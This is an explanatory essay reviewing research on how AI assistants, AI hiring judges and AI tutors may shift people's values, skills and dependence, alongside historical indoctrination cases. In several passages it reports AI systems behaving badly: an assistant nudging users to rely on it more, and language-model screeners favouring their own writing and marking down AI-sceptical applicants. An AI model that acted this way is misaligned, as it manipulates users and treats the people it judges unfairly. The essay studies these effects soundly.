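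A bias could also move along with the user. Whatever people want now, the assistant might nudge them slightly further in one direction, for example towards relying on it more. The following extension covers this case and is not part of the published model. The assistant draws the person towards M + b instead of M, where b is a constant bias:

change in V = α(M + b − V) + w(E − V)

Suppose circumstances stay the same. Once the record has caught up, M equals V, and the assistant pushes the person by αb at every step. Experience pulls the person back by w times their distance from E. These forces balance when the distance is:

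αb/w

With the default settings and a bias of 0.01, people's values settle 0.02 away from what circumstances favour. If people learned from experience a tenth as fast, the distance would be 0.2.

With no independent experience at all (w = 0), nothing balances the push. The person moves, the record follows, and the assistant pushes again from the new position. Values then move on without limit, and at every step they move by:

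αλb/(α + λ)

The same bias of 0.01 adds 0.0005 per step, or 0.5 after 1,000 steps. So whether a small bias has a small effect depends on how much people learn from sources other than the assistant.

Other people can't supply the missing feedback if their assistants share the bias. As long as people influence one another equally, contact between them spreads the shift without reducing its average. If half the population had no assistant, the average shift would be half as large, but the people without one would shift too, through their acquaintances. Biases that differed between assistants would partly cancel out, so a population that relied on a single model would be more exposed.

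### Where independent feedback could come from

In practice, w stands for any experience of the consequences of one's values that doesn't come through the assistant. Someone may learn from a failed friendship or a well-paid job that makes them miserable. But if they ask the assistant why the friendship failed, part of that lesson comes through the assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues model this kind of filtering. If half of what people learn about their circumstances comes through the assistant's record of their values, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. If 90 per cent does, the lag rises to 0.98, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent. The lag increases in this way even when the assistant has no bias.

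Besides access to independent evidence, people may need to give their own experience enough weight to disagree with the assistant. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people keep taking their own measurements but become so confident in the shared estimate that new measurements hardly affect it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence when a user's values lag behind changing circumstances. In simulations this speeds recovery, especially if the assistant also updates its record faster. However, the assistant would have to know how far the user's values were from those that circumstances favour. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on proxies for this, and a proxy based on the user's approval would recreate the trust trap.

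### What nobody has measured

Tomašev and colleagues chose the numbers in their model for illustration, and the bias of 0.01 is also invented. Changes in opinion fade after persuasion, which suggests that something pulls people back, but the experiments don't show whether it is experience, other people or forgetting. The model also assumes that a stronger pull always moves people further, whereas people sometimes react against pressure. Its time steps have no fixed length, so it can't be used to estimate whether values would lag by weeks or by decades.

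A real assistant's bias would be hard to estimate from outside. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that researchers and users know little about how companies configure their chatbots, how often they change the settings, or what the combined effects are.

No study of AI influence spans a generation. Even *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset designed to follow repeated persuasive conversations over time, covers only four weeks. The DeepMind model leaves out births and deaths, and its creators consider it reasonable only within a generation. Most of the adults in the persuasion experiments grew up before chatbots existed, so they had earlier opinions to drift back to, which a child who has always had an assistant may lack.

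## How past institutions changed what populations wanted

The best evidence on influence that lasts for generations comes from people who grew up under governments and churches that set out to shape them. Economists and psychologists have studied what these people, or their descendants, still believed decades or centuries later. The studies vary in strength, mainly because historical events produced much better comparison groups for some than for others.

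### Parents, teachers and peers

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues point out in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) that people get their attitudes from parents, peers, their own experience, and third parties such as the state, media and experts. Researchers who study cultural evolution call transmission from parents "vertical", from teachers and other unrelated adults "oblique", and between people of the same age "horizontal".

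If children copied only their parents, a view could spread only when the families who held it had more children than other families. Parents also don't coordinate what they teach, whereas a ministry can give every pupil the same textbook.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the difference. Each child adopts the parents' view with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise adopts the teacher's. Every school then starts to teach a new view that nobody held before. The share of people with the old view falls by 40 per cent each generation, so the new view reaches 40 per cent of the first generation, 64 per cent of the second and 78 per cent of the third.

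Suppose the schools then become neutral, and children who don't follow their parents copy a random adult. The new view stays at 78 per cent, because copying at random favours neither view. If the schools taught the old view again, the new one would still have 28 per cent support two generations later.

Real parents can resist the influence of schools. In a model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, parents whose view is rare work harder to pass it on, because they expect influences outside the family to undo their efforts. Children's peers are less likely to weaken the schools' influence, since they have had the same teachers.

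### What schools changed

The best evidence on teaching comes from China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010 with the open intention of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only students just starting high school got the new books. Two students from the same province who started a year apart could therefore have studied different textbooks.

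Cantoni and colleagues compared these neighbouring year groups, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched between those year groups. This method, called difference in differences, removes lasting differences between provinces as well as nationwide changes from one year group to the next.

In a survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all as the government intended. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation. On the median question, the textbooks persuaded about 8 per cent of the students who would not otherwise have held the intended view. They had no clear effect on national identity, and views on protecting the environment moved slightly away from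 what the government intended.

The main objection is that the sample may be unrepresentative. Peking University admits an academic elite, and only 18.6 per cent of invited students completed the online survey. The researchers later gave paper questionnaires to students who had not responded, and 78 per cent completed them. The effect went in the same direction as before on 8 of 12 measures, which is only moderately reassuring. Students may also have given politically safe answers, but 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale, so many were willing to be critical.

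Nazi schools had far more extreme aims. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the schools' lasting influence in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They compared people by decade of birth, and counted as committed anti-Semites those who chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three hostile statements about Jews. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the difference was 5.8 percentage points.

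This comparison is weaker than the Chinese one because almost no Germans of that age escaped Nazi rule. Children born in the 1930s also lived through war, defeat and occupation, and the youngest were only six when the regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect to schools and youth organisations partly by ruling out other causes. Towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members per head showed no extra rise in anti-Semitism among this generation, while schooling was much the same everywhere.

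Their geographical evidence is more persuasive. The rise was largest in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. Wartime hardship alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Schooling seems to have worked best where it confirmed what people around the child already believed.

### How long preferences took to change back

This generation's anti-Semitism was still present in the surveys more than fifty years after the regime fell. The rate of anti-Semitism among people born after 1950 was about a third as high, so the population seems to have recovered largely because new generations replaced the old. The recovery was incomplete, because in towns where the 1930s generation was most extreme, people born after 1975 were also more anti-Semitic than expected from their town's early voting record.

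Local attitudes can outlast governments by centuries. In *Hatred transformed*, Voigtländer and Voth report that towns that had pogroms in 1350, during the Black Death, remained more anti-Semitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s.

East Germany shows people changing back in more detail, because researchers have questioned some of the same individuals repeatedly since reunification. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) asked whether four decades of communism had changed what people wanted from the state. They compared East Germans with West Germans because both had lived under the same political system before 1945 and did so again after 1990. Their data came from a national survey in which people said, in 1997 and 2002, who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, ill, old or in need of care.

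East Germans were more likely to choose the state, especially older ones, who had lived under communism longer. The gap between East and West Germans narrowed from the first survey to the second. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if it kept narrowing at the same rate, it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to younger people replacing older ones, and the rest to individuals changing their minds.

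That estimate now looks too optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017. In 1997, East Germans had been 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state support, depending on the question. The gap shrank by 3.6 to 6.5 points over the next five years, then much more slowly. For support during illness, it was still 9.8 points in 2017, having shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close.

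The same calculation gives 144 years for views on old age and 208 for views on people who need care, whereas views on unemployment would have converged by 2025. The two long projections are very uncertain because the change on these questions after 2002 was too small to distinguish from zero. The slowdown matters more than these projections. People who answered all three surveys showed no significant further convergence after 2002.

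The gap between East and West Germans also shrank partly because West Germans grew more favourable to state support between 1997 and 2017. Griaznova (2025), in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, suggests that each half of Germany may have influenced the other. If so, the shrinking gap does not show that East Germans were returning to what they would have wanted without communism.

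Other attitudes changed at different speeds. Heineck and Süssmuth (2010) found that East and West Germans had fully converged in their willingness to take risks, but not in trust or in their views on fairness.

### Whether communism caused the difference

The most serious objection is that the two halves of Germany already differed before the country was divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann point out in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020) that the border followed old state and provincial boundaries. In the December 1924 election, the Communist Party won about 10 per cent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 5 per cent in the West. Left-wing parties together won 40.6 per cent in the East and 25.4 per cent in the West. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had concluded from the 1898 election that the West was, if anything, more favourable to state intervention,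 but the later evidence is more detailed.

About a fifth of the East's population also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. According to survey evidence cited by Becker and colleagues, these people wanted a smaller role for the state than even the original West Germans did. Their move would have widened the gap by raising average support for state involvement in the East and lowering it in the West.

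Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under communism, and that individuals' views converged once they lived under the same system. The first finding is weaker evidence, because the people who chose to leave before 1961 also came from the older generations, and their departure could have produced the same pattern. The second is stronger evidence, because a fixed regional difference would not shrink among the same people over time.

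The collapse of the East German economy after 1990 could also have made people want more help from the state. Adjusting for regional unemployment reduces the estimated difference between East and West Germans in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third. Communism probably changed preferences, but by less than the raw gap suggests, and some of the remaining difference may predate East Germany.

### A change that nobody taught

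Schools and states tried to change people's views directly, but the medieval Western Church may have changed people's psychology indirectly, by restricting whom they could marry. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues proposed this in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019). European families were organised much like those elsewhere until the Church began to ban marriage between cousins and other relatives, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019). On this theory, the bans broke up large kin networks, so people had to rely more on strangers and, over centuries, became more individualistic.

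Schulz and colleagues compared populations by how long they had lived under the Western Church before 1500. They compared countries, regions within Europe, and children of immigrants who had grown up in the same European country. Longer exposure went with weaker kinship ties, more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that their measure of kinship also helps to predict which diplomats in New York leave parking tickets unpaid.

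These are correlations, and much else happened in Europe over those centuries. The behavioural economist David Huffman told Science News that he was fairly convinced by the correlations but not by the causal explanation. The bans may, for instance, have taken hold in places that were already becoming more individualistic. The comparisons within Europe make some rival explanations less likely, but this is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of cause and effect.

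If the theory is right, though, it is the closest parallel to dog breeding, because the Church regulated marriage and individualism followed as a side effect. An AI companion that changed whom people confide in or depend on could likewise affect their values without expressing an opinion about those values. Such a change might or might not be harmful. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, said that looser kinship was not better and involved trade-offs, since close families provide a financial safety net.

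### Where families and outside contacts resisted

Some German families protected their children from Nazi teaching. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who wrote that his generation had no chance unless their parents were "brave enough to resist the tide", and that few were. Nazi schooling also had much less effect in districts with little history of anti-Semitic voting, where children presumably heard fewer people confirm what they were taught.

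Cantoni and colleagues found no comparable protection in China. Students who followed foreign media, or whose parents belonged to the Communist Party, held different political attitudes from other students. But neither factor significantly changed how much the new textbooks shifted their views.

Families can slow recovery from indoctrination as well as indoctrination itself. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism. Those with an East German parent were more favourable to the state, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no detectable difference. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and many of those with Eastern parents were presumably born in the East themselves, so it is hard to separate the influence of parents from that of place. Across the whole group, young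 people's views closely followed their parents'.

People who openly oppose a government can still keep some of the expectations it encouraged. East Germans who said they had taken part in the protests of 1989 and 1990 were still significantly more favourable to state support in 1997 than West Germans on four of the five questions. People who resent an AI company could similarly keep habits they learned from its products.

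The evidence on outside contact is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research which found that East Germans without access to Western television later invested more in the stock market than those with it, the opposite of what one would expect if Western broadcasts had weakened the regime's lessons about capitalism. Pressure can also backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study which found that this happened when American authorities tried to assimilate German immigrants in the early twentieth century.

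### What carries over to AI

The textbook effects were several times larger than the effect Velez and colleagues found for the hidden chatbot campaign, but smaller than the effect they found for a single openly persuasive chatbot conversation. They also lasted much longer than the effects of chatbots. Some students had left school four years before the survey, whereas most of the political effect of talking to a chatbot disappears within a year. One likely reason is that the students spent three years on the material and needed it for their university entrance exam. An AI tutor used throughout childhood would be more like those lessons than like a single conversation.

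These cases are not a fair sample of attempts to change people, because researchers tend to study dramatic ones. Voigtländer and Voth note that earlier scientific studies of indoctrination had typically found few systematic effects. The three governments also deliberately tried to instill particular beliefs, while an AI developer may have no such goal.

AI differs from a textbook in ways that could make its influence either stronger or weaker:

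- It is personal. Cantoni and colleagues could read the old and new textbooks and count that the word "election" appeared 2 times in one and 120 times in the other. An assistant gives each person different answers, so it can adapt to individual doubts, and no single text records what it taught.
- It is continuous. Pupils eventually leave school, and East Germany ceased to exist, but someone may use an assistant from childhood to old age. The period in which preferences change back might never begin.
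- It is adjustable. China needed six years to introduce its books across nearly all provinces, partly because teachers had to be trained. A company can alter or correct an assistant everywhere within days, but the German evidence suggests that the people it had influenced would take much longer to change back.
- It has competitors. Nazi and East German schools were compulsory, and the state controlled most of what else people could read or hear. Users can switch assistants, though that helps less if training on approval has pushed them all in the same direction.

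Researchers could detect the historical changes only because some people had not been exposed to the institutions that caused them: West Germans, people born earlier or later, students who started school a year too early to get the new books, and populations outside the Western Church. AI assistants have reached most countries within a few years. If children everywhere begin using them at about the same time, researchers may have to compare people by year of birth, as Voigtländer and Voth did, and will struggle to separate the effects of AI from everything else that happened to the same generation. Introducing AI tutors in some districts a few years before others would allow a better comparison, at least until the last district adopted them.

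## How people adapt to being judged by AI

Chinese students studied their new politics textbooks closely partly because they needed them for the university entrance exam. Anyone who sets an exam or decides whom to hire gives people a reason to become what the judge rewards. If AI systems do more of this judging, people may adapt to them, much as breeders select for the traits a show judge prefers, even if the systems never try to persuade anyone.

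Such adaptation causes preference drift only if it goes through three steps. First, people display what they think the AI rewards. Then they change in ways that persist when no AI is judging them. Finally, they pass the change on to others, such as children, pupils or colleagues. An applicant who ticks "analytical" on a form has taken only the first step. If she spends years practising analysis and neglecting her other abilities, she has changed, and she may then teach her children to do the same.

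### What people show an AI judge

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested how people present themselves to AI assessors in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which covers twelve studies and 13,342 participants. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half expected an AI to assess how they approached a task, and half expected a person to do it. On seven-point scales, people facing the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). Both differences are just over 0.4 standard deviations.

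The effect was 0.30 standard deviations in a representative American sample, and was stronger among younger people. It was 0.25 among freelancers applying for a real job, though the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement. Exploratory measures in another study suggest that people facing assessment by an AI also present themselves as less creative and less concerned with ethical and social matters.

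Nobody had told these people what the AI rewarded. They assumed, perhaps wrongly, that AI values analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be mistaken, the effect disappeared. When they asked others to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. So people can adapt to a preference that the AI doesn't have. Unlike breeders, who could see which dogs won, rejected applicants often never learn why they were rejected.

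To test whether people presenting themselves differently to an AI could change who gets a job, the researchers had participants describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, with some facing an AI once and a human once. If an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27 per cent of participants would be accepted only under AI assessment. This probably overstates the effect on real hiring. Some people near the cut-off would land on different sides of it just by answering twice. Employers also tend to have a fixed number of places, so their choice would change only if some applicants raised their scores more than others.

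People also work differently for an AI judge. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with bonuses for the best. Workers knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge them, and all saw the same three criteria. With ChatGPT as judge, they wrote longer captions (251 characters compared with 229) in less time, and were almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text. For a given length, the captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse.

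### Whether AI prefers AI writing

Applicants who let a chatbot write for them may be right that AI judges favor its writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

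The measure of bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other, adjusted for measurable features of the writing. Zero means no preference, and 82 per cent means the model picks its own summary about 91 times in 100. Five larger models scored between 67 and 82 per cent. Two smaller ones scored 28 and 12 per cent, and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own writing.

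The models might have written better summaries, which is hard to rule out by statistical adjustment. But when human judges compared some of the pairs, the three models tested this way still chose their own summaries where the judges preferred the human ones. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced its bias towards its own writing, as did taking a majority vote between it and two small models.

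| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The bias seems to matter less when models see a whole application than when they see only two summaries, as in the paired comparisons. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. The largest average gain for any model's letters was 0.45 points when the scoring models saw only the letter, and 0.12 when they also saw the CV. No model favoured its own letters by more than 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

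Small differences can still keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of this, in addition to those displaced by random variation in the scores. The test included no human-written letters and none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show how someone who writes without AI would fare against applicants who use those models.

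The cause of the bias is uncertain. Pagan and colleagues cite Laurito and colleagues, who found that language models rate AI text above human text in several kinds of decision, and Panickssery and colleagues, who link self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Pagan and colleagues' own analysis suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the evaluators rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read. Once the researchers accounted for such features, knowing which model wrote a letter explained almost nothing more. People could learn to write this way themselves, or get a chatbot to do it.

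### When the AI rewards an attitude

AI screening can also favour certain opinions. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI while keeping the qualifications the same. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking AI output and leaving decisions to humans.

The researchers scored each preference as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. A version that described using AI without strong trust or distrust beat the sceptical one by 81 points with Gemini 3 Flash, 79 with GPT-4o and 72 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but only 16 with the older Claude 3 Haiku. With all seven models, even a version that never mentioned AI beat the sceptical one. Open enthusiasm for AI did not reliably help. The effect was also limited when there were real differences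 in qualifications.

An employer that screened out people who check AI output would lose some of the staff most likely to notice the AI's mistakes. Sceptics could still be hired if they kept quiet in their applications, but they would have learned from the AI's screening to hide their doubts. Mao and colleagues also simulated company boards, and found that trusting boards approved 86.5 per cent of flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9 per cent. But GPT-4o played the directors, so this is weak evidence about people.

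### How many employers use AI

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) was followed two months later by *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* (Hale, 2026). The figure depends heavily on what counts as use, since an employer might use AI to write a job advertisement without letting it reject applicants.

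Human involvement could reduce the pressure to adapt. When Goergen and colleagues told people that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision, the shift towards analytical traits was smaller, though still present. More than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers surveyed by Greenhouse, a hiring software company, reported adding an extra human interview, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026).

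People who adapt to an AI interviewer are not necessarily adapting to a bad judge, because AI assessment can also work well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. Applicants interviewed by an AI were more likely to receive an offer, start the job and stay in the short term than those interviewed by a human. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups.

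### Whether the display lasts

The evidence for lasting change is thin. In the experiment where people described themselves twice, those who moved from an AI assessor to a human one described themselves as less analytical the second time, as one would expect if they were only adjusting how they presented themselves.

The closest evidence of persistence comes from people training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even when this cost them money. According to Government Technology, they played the same way two or three days later, after the researchers had told them they were no longer training anything. A few minutes of practice may have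 formed a habit, but they were playing the same game again, and no AI was judging them.

Scientific American describes a 2023 experiment in which people kept making the same biased judgements as an AI after they stopped using it. That experiment tested how people learn from an AI's advice, not how they adapt to being assessed by one. University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) quotes de Bellis saying that as people become what they think AI wants, "our humanity is lost", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

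Years of preparation might change people more than a single application does. But people have less reason to change if they can easily fake the trait being judged, and a chatbot can make anyone's cover letter sound analytical. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert, who studied the site Freelancer.com and found that AI writing made applications much less informative and that able workers were hired 19 per cent less often as a result. Employers may respond with interviews and tests that are harder to fake. Applicants would then have a stronger reason to acquire the traits these reward.

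### How adaptation could spread

Job applicants rejected by AI can still have children and influence other people, unlike dogs that breeders pass over. A trait that AI rewards would therefore have to spread mainly through culture, unless parents also chose embryos for it. Some people already take classes on getting past AI hiring filters, and schools and parents could start teaching the same skills much earlier. No study has followed such a trait from applicants to their children or pupils.

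A workforce can also change without any individual changing. The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play online games and trained a model for each client on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role. If pymetrics later trained a new model on people hired this way, the client could keep selecting people like those it already had. This feedback loop is possible, but researchers have not shown that it occurs.

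### When many employers use the same model

Suppose someone applies to ten employers. If each employer rewards a different trait, developing one of those traits helps with one application. If all ten use the same model, developing the trait it rewards helps with every application, and anyone who lacks that trait can't turn to an employer that rewards a different one. Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers an algorithmic monoculture.

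*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million people who applied through pymetrics to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms, which did not share a screening system, rejections were no more correlated than chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study counted calls from employers rather than algorithmic recommendations.

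Even so, standards varied among companies that used pymetrics. Only 42 of its models served more than one company. When the researchers had pymetrics test a random sample of applicants against 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. The models scored applicants on games, and rehearsing for a game is probably harder than rewriting a cover letter.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would, though perhaps different people. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture leaves more people without work, but it doesn't address what people do to avoid being rejected. A single standard could push everyone to adapt in the same way even if unemployment never changed.

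Using models from several companies may not be enough to create variety. In the cover letter experiment, the nine evaluator models came from four companies, yet all rewarded letters that matched the job advertisement. They agreed less about which model wrote the best letters when they were also given the CV.

Employers can also benefit from variety in how applicants are assessed. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows mathematically that firms can hire better people by making separate assessments, even if each is much less accurate than a shared algorithm. Different firms then make different mistakes, so one may spot a good applicant whom another missed. In the model, people who apply widely also benefit more when assessments vary. Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety can improve hiring, but point out that a single system combining many algorithms could do at least as well, if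 anyone could build it. Such a system might choose better workers but still give every applicant the same target to aim for.

### Whether disclosure helps

Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, advises organisations to tell applicants when they use AI and what criteria it applies. This could stop people from suppressing their intuition when the AI doesn't penalise it. But the caption writers knew the criteria and still behaved differently for ChatGPT, so disclosure may not remove the effect. Applicants would also know more accurately what the AI rewards, which could lead them to adapt to it more.

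Whether this adaptation is harmful depends on what the AI rewards. If a test measures job skills well and applicants learn to do the job better as a result, they benefit, much as guide dogs benefited from selection for healthy hips. If the AI rewards cover letters that closely match the wording of the job advertisement, telling applicants so would mainly lead more of them to repeat that wording.

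## What AI tutors do to learning and to dependence

Pupils start using AI well before they apply for jobs, often without any school arranging it. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that by June 2025, about 80 per cent of secondary pupils in one Chinese county said they used it. An AI tutor can help a pupil finish today's homework, and it can also change what the pupil can do alone next month. Developers can easily measure the help with homework through scores, ratings and hours of use, but homework is only a proxy for what pupils can do alone. Measuring that independently requires a test without the tutor.

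### How homework stops measuring learning

Suppose a pupil can solve 60 per cent of the homework questions alone, and a chatbot correctly answers 90 per cent of the rest. The homework will be 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96 per cent correct. If the pupil's own ability then falls to 40 per cent, the homework will be 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 94 per cent correct. The pupil can now solve a third fewer questions alone, but the teacher sees the mark fall by only two percentage points. With a more accurate chatbot, the fall would be even smaller. The 90 per cent figure is realistic, since Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models correctly answered about 90 per cent of school questions.

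A company might compare a tutor that gives hints with one that gives answers. Pupils given answers would probably hand in better homework in less time, and they might like that tutor more. If they also practised less and needed more help with the next topic, they would use it more. A company that chose by homework scores, satisfaction or use could then keep the tutor that teaches less.

Pupils may misjudge how well they are learning. Strömberg and colleagues cite research in which students took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly.

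University grades give mixed evidence on how far this has gone. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more tasks that AI can do, and the rise was larger where homework made up more of the grade. But *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects on grades at another large university.

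### Trials that took the tutor away

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with an open GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded version that gave hints written by teachers, or without AI. The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the guarded version raised them further. In a closed-book exam during the same 90-minute session, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, yet they did not think they had learned less. The guarded version largely removed this harm but did not clearly raise exam scores. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest in the guarded version once they realised it would not give them the answers.

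*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a much longer trial, also found that pupils made little use of a guarded tutor. It studied Khanmigo, which is made by the non-profit Khan Academy and asks guiding questions while withholding answers. For two years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khanmigo with Khan Academy's exercises in remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with software that had no conversational AI.

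The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Other research suggests that the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI would have produced similar gains, though that comparison was not randomised. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically, which will probably increase use but may not increase learning.

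Oreopoulos and colleagues tested the AI's own value more directly by giving more than 6,000 pupils in the same district practice software with or without an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor answered fewer questions but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. The clearest gain a week later was about three percentage points on one type of question they had practised, among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. This gain was only marginally significant.

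Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without access to AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. In an October revision, Contractor and Reyes report that the gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this contrast.

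A Brazilian trial found the opposite over a longer period. Business students who studied with unrestricted ChatGPT remembered 11 percentage points less about six weeks later, according to a blog post by maroffo (2026), *The Word Permanent Isn't in the Paper*.

### Giving up sooner

A pupil may be able to solve a problem but not want to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults that measured both ability and willingness. In the first two, people worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggested that someone had stopped trying.

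| Group | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, had used AI | 57% | 20% |
| First experiment, never had AI | 73% | 11% |
| Second experiment, had used AI | 71% | 10% |
| Second experiment, never had AI | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who could not solve the easier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying. The second experiment tested people before anyone had AI. The gaps shrank, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. There, people who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they had chosen how to use the AI.

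Liu and colleagues report that the general pattern extends to their third experiment, which used reading comprehension. The evidence that people perform worse after a session with AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. Since the experiments lasted only minutes and little depended on the answers, they cannot show whether people would still give up sooner the next day.

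### The fall in Chinese exam scores

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in nine schools, with up to 30 months of records for each. A survey in June 2025 asked the pupils when they had started using AI. The researchers compared pupils who started using AI with pupils who never did, using difference in differences, the same method Cantoni and colleagues used in their textbook study.

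After six months or more, AI users scored 18 per cent higher on homework, and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to about 45 minutes, but they scored 20 per cent lower in monthly closed-book exams. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower in the high school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower in the college entrance exam.

After more than five months of AI use, 81 per cent of pupils finished their homework faster than almost any pupil without AI, so most seem to have let the AI do it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results to them.

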